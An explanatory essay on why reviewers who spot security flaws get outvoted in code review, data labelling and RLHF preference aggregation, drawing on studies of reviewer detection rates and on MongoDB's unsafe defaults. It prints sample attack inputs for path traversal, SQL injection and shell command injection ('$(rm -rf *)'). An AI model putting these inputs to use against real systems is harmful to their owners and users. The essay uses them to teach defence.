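# When security-minded reviewers are outvoted: minority flags in preference aggregation

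## What does it mean for security-minded reviewers to be outvoted?

Preference aggregation turns several people's judgments of the same thing into one result, such as a label, a score or a choice between two options. Software teams do this when they review each other's code, and AI companies do it when they train language models on human ratings. It works well when all the reviewers have considered the same question and differ by chance or taste. It works badly when one reviewer has spotted a fault that the others do not know how to look for, because that reviewer can be right and still be outvoted.

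Suppose five reviewers compare two functions that an AI model wrote for a website that shows pictures from a folder. Each function takes a file name from the user and sends back the file.

```python
FOLDER = "/server/static/images"

# Function A
def serve(name):
    return open(os.path.join(FOLDER, name), "rb").read()

# Function B
def serve(name):
    path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
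    if not path.startswith(FOLDER + "/"):
        raise Exception("not allowed")
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

Suppose five reviewers compare two functions that return a picture by file name. Four prefer Function A, so it wins the vote. It is shorter, and it returns the right picture for every ordinary name they try. The fifth prefers Function B because A builds the file path from whatever the user types. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so a user who asks A for `../../../etc/passwd` receives a system file that lists the server's accounts. B works out where the path leads and refuses anything outside the picture folder.

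Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, a help page for its code-scanning tool, explains it with nearly the same pair of functions. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the path traversal entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates the likelihood of an attack as high, and MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it sixth.

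The five reviewers are invented, but something close to their vote happened in public. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues, 2025) traced a popular snippet for serving files back to a GitHub page from 2010. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and someone replied that they had tested the code and it was safe. When the warning was repeated in 2018, another developer insisted that the code was safe and that the person warning had misunderstood. The code could look safe in a test because web browsers and the command-line tool curl normally remove the `../` before they send a request, which makes the attack fail. Attackers use a program that leaves it in. When Akhoundali and colleagues searched GitHub for the same pattern and ran the projects they found, their automatic attack succeeded on 1,756 of them.

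### The basic terms

The fifth reviewer has raised a flag, meaning a statement that an item contains a specific flaw. "I don't like this one" is not a flag, and neither is a vote for Function B without a reason. A specialist is a reviewer who can usually detect the kind of flaw in question, and a generalist is one who usually cannot. The same person can be a specialist for one flaw and a generalist for another. Someone who spots path traversal at once may have no idea whether a blind user can operate the page. Expertise also comes in degrees. A reviewer who knows all about `../` could still miss a mistake in the safe function on GitHub's help page, which compares the path with the folder's name but leaves out the closing slash, so it would let a user into a neighbouring folder called `images-old`.

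How much to trust a single flag depends on the base rate, the reviewer's sensitivity, and the reviewer's false-alarm rate. If the team reviews 200 file-serving functions and 20 of them let users out of the folder, the base rate, the share of all items that are flawed, is 10 percent. If the fifth reviewer flags 16 of the 20 flawed functions, that reviewer's sensitivity is 80 percent. If the same reviewer also flags 9 of the 180 sound ones, the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. A generalist might flag one flawed function and no sound ones, for a sensitivity of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of zero.

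### Where teams and companies combine such judgments

Code review is the most familiar setting, and its rules are often not majority rules. In the review tool Gerrit, reviewers score a change from −2 to +2. According to an older version of Gerrit's *Review Labels* documentation, one +2 allows the change to go in unless someone has given a −2. A reviewer who would rather not see the change merged but can live with it gives a −1, which does not block it. The fifth reviewer could therefore block Function A on their own if they had permission to give a −2 and the confidence to use it. On GitHub, according to *About protected branches*, a project sets the number of approvals it requires. If an administrator requests changes, the merge must wait until that administrator approves, but anyone with write access can dismiss the objection if the administrator is unavailable.

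Crowdsourced labelling comes closer to a plain vote. A company or research group pays several people to label each item, then needs to combine their labels into one answer. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes majority voting as the most common method, in which the most frequent label becomes a "hard" label of 0 or 1. Four votes for "safe" and one for "unsafe" become "safe", with no record of the dissenting vote. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes two refinements. Some designers give more weight to labellers with a better record, and some keep a "soft" label, here 80 percent safe and 20 percent unsafe. A soft label shows that somebody chose "unsafe" but not why, so a considered objection looks the same as a careless click.

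Language models learn from such judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the process into four steps:

1. Human annotators rank different outputs of a model by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harm.
2. If several annotators ranked the same output, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule.
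3. The designers use the results to build a reward model, a second model that can give any output a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

In the file-serving example, the fifth reviewer's point is lost at step 2 if the designers use majority rule. At step 3 the reward model learns that A beats B, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning such choices into scores. At step 4 the language model shifts towards code like A and writes it for people who never saw the comparison. A mistaken code review lets one bad function into one project, whereas this error becomes part of how the model writes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority label, and filter out or play down the items on which annotators disagreed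 most.

AI models now do some of the judging as well. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes AutoCodeArena, which replaces human votes on pairs of programs with the verdicts of a strong language model. Several models can also form a panel. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) reports on a project in which models from different companies labelled the same items independently. The researchers measured how far the models disagreed and used the result to decide where human experts should spend their time, instead of simply taking the majority answer.

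In all these settings, a reviewer who chooses A over B has not necessarily judged A to be safe. Gerrit lets reviewers with no informed opinion give a score of 0, but a forced choice between two answers has no such option. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written repairs for each of four real vulnerabilities. Participants had to pick one even if they thought both would do. Beyond correctness, they favoured repairs that came with a clear explanation of the fix, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. These are sensible reasons, and the participants knew the exercise was about security, but someone who sees only their choices cannot tell which reason decided any of them.

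### A minority taste and a minority observation

If four reviewers instead liked Function B and the fifth preferred A because it is shorter, the fifth would also be outvoted, but only on a matter of taste. Nothing about the server would show that the other four were mistaken. In the original example, the fifth reviewer observed that a certain request will return a certain file, which is true or false regardless of what anyone prefers.

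Research on code preferences makes a similar distinction. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) counts correctness and security among the preferences with an objectively verifiable best answer, and conciseness and complexity among those without one. In the test set from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024), automatic code analysis determines the answers for 207 security pairs, while a separate part records the preferences of 18 developers. The boundary is not always clear, since only the 2024 paper treats efficiency as verifiable, but both papers treat security that way.

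A shorter function can also be either more or less safe than a longer one. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave the same requests to seven now-old AI tools. For a picture-serving function, Google's Gemini wrote code that used the file name without checking it, while IBM's watsonx wrote two safe lines that called a ready-made routine with the check built in. For a function that contacts a web address, watsonx wrote seven lines that an attacker could exploit, while Amazon's CodeWhisperer wrote 43 lines with the necessary checks. A reviewer who always votes for the shorter function will sometimes choose the safe one by luck.

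The distinction matters because much of the criticism of majority voting concerns a different problem, the silencing of minority groups. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority votes do this by treating disagreement as noise, above all in subjective tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. It discusses keeping the whole spread of opinion as a remedy. That may be enough for questions of taste or offence, but it is not enough for Function A, because recording that opinions differ on whether strangers can read the password file does nothing to protect the file.

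### Three roles for the people who judge

Coyne sorts these cases more generally by asking why designers should listen to annotators. On the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would if they had the time. On the evidence model, their judgments are independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. On the authority model, annotators have some right to decide, because they represent the wider population and the designers have agreed to be bound by them. The choice of model affects which annotators to recruit, how to check their work and how to combine it.

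| Role of the annotators | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' answers or with one another | A single label is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise | Agreement with one another | A single label is usually enough |
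| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Not by agreement | Keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

On the extension model, designers who want secure code would side with the fifth reviewer once they understood the flag, and could overrule the other four, but they have to hear of the flag first. Recruitment may also work against the designers, because a specialist who sees flaws they miss will look like a poor judge. Coyne cites OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, which used a soft cut-off for annotators who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time.

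Under the authority model, the four reviewers' preference for short functions should count if they represent the people who will use and maintain the code. But a path containing `../` can still lead outside the folder, regardless of their authority.

A vulnerability flag is therefore mainly evidence about a fact. Anyone can check it by sending the request with a program that leaves the path unchanged and seeing whether the file comes back. Coyne puts factual accuracy in the same category, such as whether a model has stated a medicine's dose correctly. For these questions, Coyne recommends choosing annotators for their knowledge and perhaps excluding those who lack it.

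The table's advice to take a majority on factual judgments depends on having followed the advice about selection. Coyne defends a single label for facts by appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than one voter and becomes more so as the group grows. Four generalists who cannot spot path traversal are not more likely to be right than wrong about functions that have the flaw. In a mixed group, checking reviewers by how well they agree with one another makes the problem worse, because it singles out the specialist as the outlier.

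Ghafouri and colleagues question the assumption that every recorded answer expresses a view, since some people answer because the form requires it. In their analysis of human feedback data, removing the annotators who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The four votes for Function A may be good evidence that it reads well, but they may provide no evidence about the path if none of the four voters thought about it.

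### Where preference comes back in

Reviewers can agree that Function A is exploitable and still disagree about what to do. If it runs only on its author's own computer, with file names that the author types, the risk may be too small to justify the extra lines of code. Some of the maintainers whom Akhoundali and colleagues contacted reasoned this way. Projects turned down 24 of the proposed fixes. In two of those cases, maintainers replied that the code was only for development, and in a third, that the server was only for testing. The researchers answer that such code leaves a machine open to attackers on the network for as long as it runs. That answer concerns the facts about the risk, but whoever has to live with the consequences should still decide how much of it to accept.

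Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately, with a procedure suited to each. Reviewers with the right knowledge would report on exploitability, and a wider group would report on readability. How much each quality should count when they conflict remains open, and Coyne treats this as a new question to which the same three models apply. Still, people can weigh a risk against the benefit of a shorter function only if they know about the risk.

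### When the lone reviewer is wrong

The fifth reviewer can still be wrong. Someone who has learned never to pass a user's file name straight into a file-serving call would probably flag the two safe lines from watsonx. Those lines pass the name directly to `send_from_directory`, which blocks any attempt to leave the folder, and *Uploading Files*, a page in the documentation for the Flask web framework, uses it to serve files. Here the four who see no problem would be correct, and a rule that always sided with the objector would reject good code.

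Automatic tools raise doubtful flags too. To find files that were likely to be vulnerable, Akhoundali and colleagues first used a program that inspects code without running it. They managed to run 4,489 of the files it flagged, and their attack worked on 1,756 and failed on the other 2,733. A failed attack does not prove that a file is safe, as the developers who tested with their browsers found out, but it would be rash to treat all 2,733 as vulnerable.

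A flag can lose four to one whether it is correct or mistaken, so the vote count alone cannot show which it is. That takes other information, such as how often the reviewer has been right about similar code, or what happens when someone sends the request.

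## How many reviewers notice a security flaw?

In the file-serving example, one reviewer in five noticed the flaw. When researchers tested real reviewers, mostly professional developers, without telling them to look for security problems, between 3 and 65 percent noticed a given flaw. Directly asking reviewers to check security raises the share considerably, but some flaws are still missed by more than half of the people who look for them.

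### Reviewing code without a warning

In 2021, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a code review and told them only that the research was about improving such reviews. Each participant read about 140 lines of Java from a system that manages employees' holidays. The researchers had planted one of two security flaws in the code and decided at random who received which. In simplified form, the flawed lines looked like this:

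```java
// Version 1: look up an employee in the database
query = "SELECT * FROM employees WHERE id = '" + employeeID + "'";

// Version 2: work out the price of extra days of holiday
cost = daysToBuy * pricePerDay;
```

Neither program checks what the user types. Version 1 allows SQL injection, an attack in which someone types part of a database command where the program expects ordinary data. A user who enters `' or '1'='1` as an ID makes the condition true for everyone, so the database returns every employee. Version 2 lets an employee buy minus ten days, which makes the company owe the employee money.

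Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) reported it. Of the 66 who received the negative-number flaw, only 14 (21 percent) did. Braz and colleagues describe the first flaw as seven times more likely to be found, but that figure compares odds; the share of people who noticed it was about three times as high. The researchers attribute the gap to familiarity. SQL injection appears in textbooks and even in popular culture, whereas a reviewer of the holiday calculation has to think up the attack.

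The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let people look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 | 14 |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |

Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants missed the vulnerability. Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason, because participants who found an ordinary bug in the same code were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. Some stopped looking too early. In the negative-number group, eight participants explained that they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

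Three of the participants who reported the SQL injection only after the warning explained that they had noticed it the first time but were not confident that it was a problem. In a real team, they would have kept a correct observation to themselves, and no method of counting votes could have taken it into account.

### What changes when someone asks about security

The warning in that experiment also gave people a second chance to read the code, which alone might have helped. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by giving 150 participants different instructions before a single review. The code, 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website, had two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can defeat by rapid guessing. It also copied users' details into a log file whenever a certain database error occurred, exposing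 them to anyone who could read the log.

Among the 33 people who received ordinary instructions, seven (21 percent) noticed the MD5 problem and one (3 percent) noticed the log problem. Another 41 people learned beforehand that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability. Of these, 25 (61 percent) noticed the MD5 problem and 19 (46 percent) noticed the log problem. Because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, the one sentence of added instruction very likely caused the difference.

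The other 76 participants received the same request plus a checklist. The checklist had 22 questions for 35 of them and seven for the other 41, and all seven applied to the code. Both lists included questions that pointed towards the two flaws, but neither improved detection significantly over the request alone. With the short list, 28 of 41 people noticed the MD5 problem and 19 noticed the log problem.

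The participants' own explanations fit these results. Several people with ordinary instructions said they had concentrated on other things, such as the code's structure and readability. Others lacked the necessary knowledge, which instructions to look for security problems cannot provide. Among those who received such instructions, the most common explanation for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience.

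These percentages help explain how a correct flag ends up in the minority. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each has the same chance of noticing a flaw as the participants in these experiments. The table shows how often at least one reviewer would notice it, and how often at least three would, which is enough to win a vote.

| Flaw | Asked about security? | Share who noticed | At least one of five | At least three of five |
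|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No | 65% | 99% | 76% |
| Negative number | No | 21% | 70% | 7% |
| MD5 passwords | No | 21% | 70% | 7% |
| MD5 passwords | Yes | 61% | 99% | 70% |
| Details in the log | No | 3% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Details in the log | Yes | 46% | 96% | 43% |

With ordinary instructions, at least one reviewer would usually notice the MD5 problem but be outvoted. Asking about security would make it a majority finding most of the time. A team of five would usually miss the log problem entirely unless asked about security. If asked, at least one reviewer would almost always notice it, but in about half of all teams those who did would be outnumbered. For a flaw like this one, a team that asks about security and then takes a majority vote loses much of what it gained by asking.

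Real reviewers are not fully independent, since colleagues often share the same training and the same gaps in knowledge. This makes all five more likely to miss the same flaw, so the figures for "at least one" are probably too high.

The experiments also measured only sensitivity, which a reviewer can raise by objecting to everything. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known flaws of three well-known types. Nobody found all seven. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Braz and colleagues note that the earlier researchers warned that manual review could become impractical because it takes several people to find a flaw. More people will also raise more false alarms, which someone has to separate from the real flaws.

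### Choosing the safer of two programs

People who supply training data for language models often compare two programs instead of searching one for faults. The security test in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* used a similar task. Three developers compared each of 207 pairs of short Python programs, one secure and one vulnerable, and the majority verdict was used. Of the 18 developers on the team, two-thirds had computer science degrees and nearly all had programmed for more than two years. Developers spent an average of about nine minutes on each security or efficiency comparison.

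The majority scored 59.7 percent, where guessing would score 50. That sounds as if the developers often preferred the vulnerable program, but they rarely did. They judged 73.9 percent of the pairs to be equally secure, and the scoring gave half a point for each tie. It is possible to work backwards from these two numbers:

- Half of 73.9 is about 37, so ties contributed 37 of the 59.7 points.
- The remaining 22.7 points came from pairs on which the majority chose correctly.
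- That leaves 3.4 percent of pairs on which it chose the vulnerable program.

In whole numbers, the majority was right on 47 pairs, wrong on seven and undecided on 153. This pattern is unusual compared with the results of the same calculation for the other two qualities in the study.

| Question | Majority right | Tie | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which program works correctly? | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
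| Which program is faster? | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Which program is more secure? | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

When the majority took a side, it was right 87 percent of the time on security and 78 percent of the time on speed. But the developers usually saw no difference in security. A tied verdict can also hide a correct minority, since the majority verdict would still be a tie if one developer picked the secure program and the other two saw no difference.

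The developers' confidence ratings gave no warning either. They reported high confidence in 80.8 percent of the security judgments and very high confidence in the other 19.2 percent. Because the ratings varied so little, giving more weight to confident developers would have done little to rescue good judgments.

On at least one pair, all three developers chose the vulnerable program. Both programs ask the operating system about a running process, identified by a number called `pid`. In simplified form, they differ like this:

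```python
# Vulnerable
os.popen("ps -p " + pid)

# Secure
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid])
```

The vulnerable version builds a line of text and passes it to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If an attacker supplies `$(rm -rf *)` instead of a number, the shell deletes files. The secure version passes the same characters directly to `ps`, which treats them as a malformed process number. The two versions do the same thing for every normal input, much like the two file-serving functions.

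Automatic analysers determined which code counted as secure in these results. The researchers started with 351 pieces of code that analysers had marked as vulnerable, had the language model GPT-4o repair each one, and ran the analysers again to confirm that the warning had disappeared. No one had to show that an attacker could exploit the original code, so some of the developers' ties may have been reasonable. The analysers' results are still good evidence in cases like the one above, where the dangerous command is easy to demonstrate.

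The researchers also trained language models to choose the better of two programs according to a stated criterion. One, based on Mistral Nemo, chose the secure program 95.2 percent of the time when the criterion was about security, but only 82.6 percent of the time when the criterion was left blank. A smaller model fell from 91.8 to 73.9 percent. With a general criterion, the two models still scored 92.3 and 91.8 percent. Leaving the criterion blank is therefore a poor way to collect security judgments from a model, just as ordinary instructions were a poor way to collect them from people.

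### Which flaws get through in real projects

Experiments have strangers review short programs. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) instead studied eight years of reviews in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires a review for every change. They searched the comments for 105 security-related words, read the results and confirmed 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security flaw. They then used the project's bug tracker to find security flaws that reviewers had missed, and traced them to 374 reviews that had approved the faulty code.

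Because the two groups came from separate searches, 516 out of 890, or 58 percent, is not a reliable estimate of how often reviewers catch flaws. The differences between types of flaw are more informative.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failing to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
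| Poor coordination between tasks that run at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a buffer's size | 65 | 17 |
| Exposing something to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 |
| Failing to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Using a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues found that reviewers were good at noticing flaws visible in a few lines of code, such as a call to an unsafe function, and bad at noticing flaws that required running the code or understanding more of the system. Path traversal belongs to the second group, since Function A looks harmless until somebody thinks of an input containing `../`.

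The method probably exaggerates some of these differences. The search words included "race" and "overflow", which reviewers naturally use when they discuss certain flaws. The search would have missed a comment like "what if this is negative?", which contains none of the 105 words. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a contrast as large as 53 to 0 against 9 to 72.

Paul and colleagues counted a flaw as caught only if the code's author admitted the problem or made the recommended change. The 516 successes therefore exclude cases where a reviewer gave a correct warning but did not persuade the author. If the flaw later turned up in the bug tracker, that review could count as a miss.

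### Does adding reviewers help?

Open-source developers often quote Linus's law, the idea that with enough people looking at the code, every bug becomes easy to find. The evidence on security flaws is mixed. Paul and colleagues found that the number of reviewers in Chromium OS made no significant difference to whether a review caught a flaw, once they controlled for other features of the change. *A Security Perspective on Code Review* compared 114 security issues that reviewers of the Chromium browser had raised with 71 that they had missed, and reported initial evidence that reviews with more than two reviewers did better.

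A much larger analysis of the same browser, covering 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release, suggested the opposite. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously helped review vulnerability fixes.

This does not show that extra reviewers cause harm. A sensible project sends its most difficult and exposed code to more people. That code will then have both more reviewers and more vulnerabilities, even if each reviewer makes it safer, just as patients who see many doctors tend to be sicker than patients who see one. Adjusting for file size does not solve this, because a short piece of code that handles passwords can be far more dangerous than a long one that draws menus. Files that change often also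 collect more reviewers and have more chances to acquire a flaw. Attackers and security researchers probably look harder at important files too, so they would find more of the flaws in those files.

Extra reviewers could do some harm if each relies on the others. A participant in *Less is More* who missed the MD5 problem assumed that "there would be some separate security assessment". One remark doesn't show how common this is. To measure the effect, a project would have to assign the number of reviewers at random, so that difficult code did not automatically get more of them.

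The finding about reviewers who had worked on vulnerability fixes has the same limitation, since a project may choose those people for particular files. But it fits a wider pattern in which general experience poorly predicts who will notice a security flaw. In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were slightly less likely to catch one, while those more familiar with the file were more likely to. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that ordinary reviews do not teach the necessary skills. In the experiment with the holiday system, years of professional experience did not predict success, but a habit of thinking about vulnerabilities while writing code did.

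A manager therefore cannot find the specialists by looking for the most senior people. Testing whether reviewers catch known flaws is more direct. Adding two more generalists to a panel may also do little except shrink the specialist's share of the vote.

### What happens after someone raises a concern

A security flaw doesn't always get fixed after a reviewer points it out. In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied what happened after reviewers raised security concerns in two open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. They used a measure of textual similarity to select the most promising of 135,560 review comments, read 6,146 by hand, and identified 188 security concerns in OpenSSL and 123 in PHP.

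Reviewers seldom described an attack. In a random sample of 400 comments from OpenSSL, 84 mentioned a weakness that could lead to a security problem, but only four described an explicit vulnerability. The corresponding numbers for PHP were 67 and two. One OpenSSL reviewer warned that "bad things will happen" if the program released an object too early. A warning like this identifies a specific flaw, but a colleague who does not know how attackers exploit such mistakes may read it as a remark about tidiness.

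Developers tried to fix 39 to 41 percent of the concerns, depending on the project. They explained and dismissed another 14 to 26 percent in discussion. They acknowledged 30 to 36 percent but did not change the code in that review. In some of these cases, developers agreed to make the repair in a separate change. In others, which made up 18 to 20 percent of all concerns, the problem remained because people could not agree on the right solution.

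That last group shows that a flag can fail even when nobody proves it wrong. The developers may all have agreed that the code had a weakness but argued about how to fix it. In the file-serving example, one person might want to block every name that contains `../`, while another wants to check where the finished path leads. If they merge the code before deciding, strangers can read the server's files in the meantime.

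In 6 to 9 percent of cases, or roughly two dozen of the 311 concerns across the two projects, the project merged code while discussion of the concern was still unresolved. Charoenwet and colleagues were looking for weaknesses that could lead to security problems, so these merges may not all have created something an attacker could use. The reviews also didn't settle disagreements by a formal vote, but they show how a correct warning can disappear even in a project that allows long, written discussions.

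The reviewers' concerns also differed from the vulnerabilities already known in the two projects. Memory errors and poor resource management each made up 17 to 29 percent of the known vulnerabilities, depending on the project, but only 4 to 9 percent of the concerns. The comparison is imperfect because good reviewers and automatic tests may have removed many such errors before anyone had to comment. Reviewers may also have discussed the flaws they knew best and missed some of the most damaging ones.

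### How far do specialists agree?

If specialists usually noticed the same flaws, a team could add a second specialist and expect support for the first one's correct flags. *Less is More* offers a little evidence that they do. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave the code to two security engineers, with five and two years of professional security experience, and each pointed out both flaws. Only one of the 33 participants given ordinary instructions noticed the log problem. But two engineers and two well-known flaws are far too few to estimate how often specialists agree.

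Larger studies report agreement on a different task. Two researchers working with Paul's data independently decided whether a review comment had identified a real security flaw. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.94. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. A second researcher also sorted 200 of the flaws by type and put 194 in the same group as before. Charoenwet and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.84 for the PHP comments and 0.70 for OpenSSL.

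These figures are high, but the people who produced them had already seen a reviewer's comment pointing to the suspicious line. Paul's team could also see how the author had responded. It is much easier to agree with a warning than to find the problem independently. The figures are encouraging for a team that sends a lone flag to a second specialist, because the flag shows that person where to look. They are weak evidence of what would happen if both specialists read the code from the beginning.

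Even projects that employ several specialists do not always record each one's opinion separately. For *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed secure code to train language models. Three security experts, each with more than five years of experience, spent three weeks checking 17,907 pieces of code that automatic tools had marked as possibly vulnerable. They worked together and repaired what they found, which produced a cleaner collection of code but did not measure how often one expert saw a flaw that the other two had missed.

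A breakdown by type of flaw would require several specialists to examine the same code separately, without hints. The Chromium OS results suggest that specialists would probably agree most often about dangerous functions and other problems visible in a few lines. They would probably agree less about access control or the use of a resource after its release, where each person has to work out how distant parts of the program interact. For such flaws, even a panel of only specialists could outvote the one member who had followed the code far enough to find the problem.

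## Are unsafe defaults and accessibility failures missed in the same way?

Reviewers miss unsafe defaults and accessibility failures for much the same reason they miss path traversal, which is that the code works in every case they try. The two differ in what a reviewer must do to notice them. An unsafe default does no harm until someone installs the software where strangers can reach it, while an accessibility failure prevents some people from using the software from the first day. A reviewer can often find an accessibility failure by using only the keyboard.

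### Settings that work at once

An unsafe default is a setting that works immediately and is dangerous if nobody changes it. Debug mode, for example, shows detailed error messages to help a developer, but on a public website it shows them to attackers too. A program with certificate checks turned off connects to a server without confirming whose server it is, so an impostor can read whatever the program sends. If a database accepts connections from the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can read its contents.

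A reviewer who runs code with an unsafe default sees only the benefit. For example, a program may refuse to connect to the team's test server until certificate checks are turned off, which makes the safe version look broken. Nothing goes wrong during the test because no impostor is there to exploit the missing checks. Reading the code may not reveal the problem either, since an unsafe default is often a missing line rather than a wrong one.

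### How MongoDB users lost their data

For years MongoDB, a popular database program, accepted requests from any network connected to its computer and did not ask for a password. A developer could install it and start storing data at once. If the computer was open to the internet, strangers could read, change or delete that data. One line in the settings file would have prevented this:

```
bind_ip = 127.0.0.1
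```

The address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, means "this computer". With this line, the database ignores requests from other machines.

Several people noticed that MongoDB's default was unsafe. One user wrote in its public issue tracker that anyone in the world could reach the database, and asked for a safer default. McCallum (2011) added the line above to Fedora Linux's version of MongoDB in *make mongod bind to localhost by default*. Shtylman reported the same problem in the company's own package for Debian Linux in *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default*. Jonas H wrote in *mongod should not bind to 0.0.0.0 by default* that the change would protect "stupid people (like me)" from a serious security problem.

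The tracker lets users vote for issues, and Shtylman's warning has two votes while Jonas H's has none. Nothing shows that MongoDB decided by votes, but a company that did would have put both warnings near the bottom of its list. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, dates Shtylman's warning to February 2012 and reports in *It's the Data, Stupid!* that MongoDB then took a little over two years to change the setting.

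Even then, the change covered only the official packages for common Linux systems. Saarland University's *Cybersecurity students from Saarbrücken discover security gaps in 39,890 online databases* (February 2015) reported that three students had found the unprotected databases through a public search engine. One database appeared to hold the addresses and phone numbers of about eight million customers of a French phone company. The university contacted MongoDB and the authorities.

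Later, Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* counted at least 35,000 open databases. Many ran newer versions, which Shodan took as a sign that users were switching off the safe default. Some probably were, but anyone who installed a newer version without using those Linux packages would still have had the old default.

In late December 2016, attackers began searching for open MongoDB databases, deleting the contents and leaving a note demanding payment in bitcoin. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that by January 10, more than 52,000 databases were open to the public and attackers had erased at least 29,000. Rival attackers replaced one another's notes, so victims could not tell who, if anyone, had a copy of their data. Hardly any victims who paid got their data back. In September, attackers hit another 26,000 servers within days, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit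 by ransomware* (2017).

Version 3.6 made localhost the default for every copy of MongoDB. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) warned users that programs on other machines might now see the error "Connection refused". A reviewer testing the old and new versions from another machine would have seen this error but not the security benefit. The ticket for this change had no votes either.

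The new default did not end the problem, because people can undo it. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found about 3,100 databases open to the internet without access restrictions, of which attackers had already wiped 1,416. Morag also found 763 container images (ready-made software packages) with a line that tells MongoDB to accept requests from any address. Two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each. The line exposes the database only if someone who runs the package also connects it to the outside network, as people commonly do. A reviewer who flags the line is therefore right about some installations and wrong about others, and cannot tell which from the code.

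### A button that only a mouse can press

Web pages have a similar problem with controls that look right and respond to a click. Here are two ways to make a Save button:

```html
<!-- Version 1 -->
<div class="button" onclick="save()">Save</div>

<!-- Version 2 -->
<button class="button" onclick="save()">Save</button>
```

With suitable styling, the two look identical, and clicking either one saves the user's work. The difference appears when someone cannot use a mouse:

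1. A keyboard user presses Tab to move from one control to the next. The browser stops at Version 2 but skips Version 1, because a `div` is just a box for grouping content.
2. At Version 2, pressing Enter or the space bar saves the work. At Version 1 there is nothing to press, because the user never reached it.
3. A blind user's screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, announces Version 2 as "Save, button". It may read Version 1 as the plain word "Save". Some screen readers can detect the click action and imitate a mouse, but a sighted person who relies on the keyboard gets no such help.

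A partial repair can make matters worse. Adding `role="button"` to Version 1 makes the screen reader announce a button, but the user cannot reach it with Tab or press it with Enter unless the developer adds those abilities separately. The `role` setting is part of ARIA, a set of labels that describe a page's parts to screen readers and similar tools.

Checking keyboard access needs no special knowledge, unlike recognizing a path traversal attack. Any of five reviewers could press Tab and see whether it works. If four of them use only the mouse, they will vote as though the two versions were equal, or prefer whichever looks nicer.

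### How well do people find accessibility problems?

Evaluators usually judge a page against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international standard whose rules are called success criteria. Under the second version, at least 80 percent of knowledgeable evaluators were expected to agree on whether a page met a given criterion. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2012), in *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?*, tested this by asking 25 experienced evaluators to judge four web pages independently. Agreement almost never reached 80 percent and averaged between 70 and 75 percent. Novices with some training agreed with one another about as often but made more mistakes.

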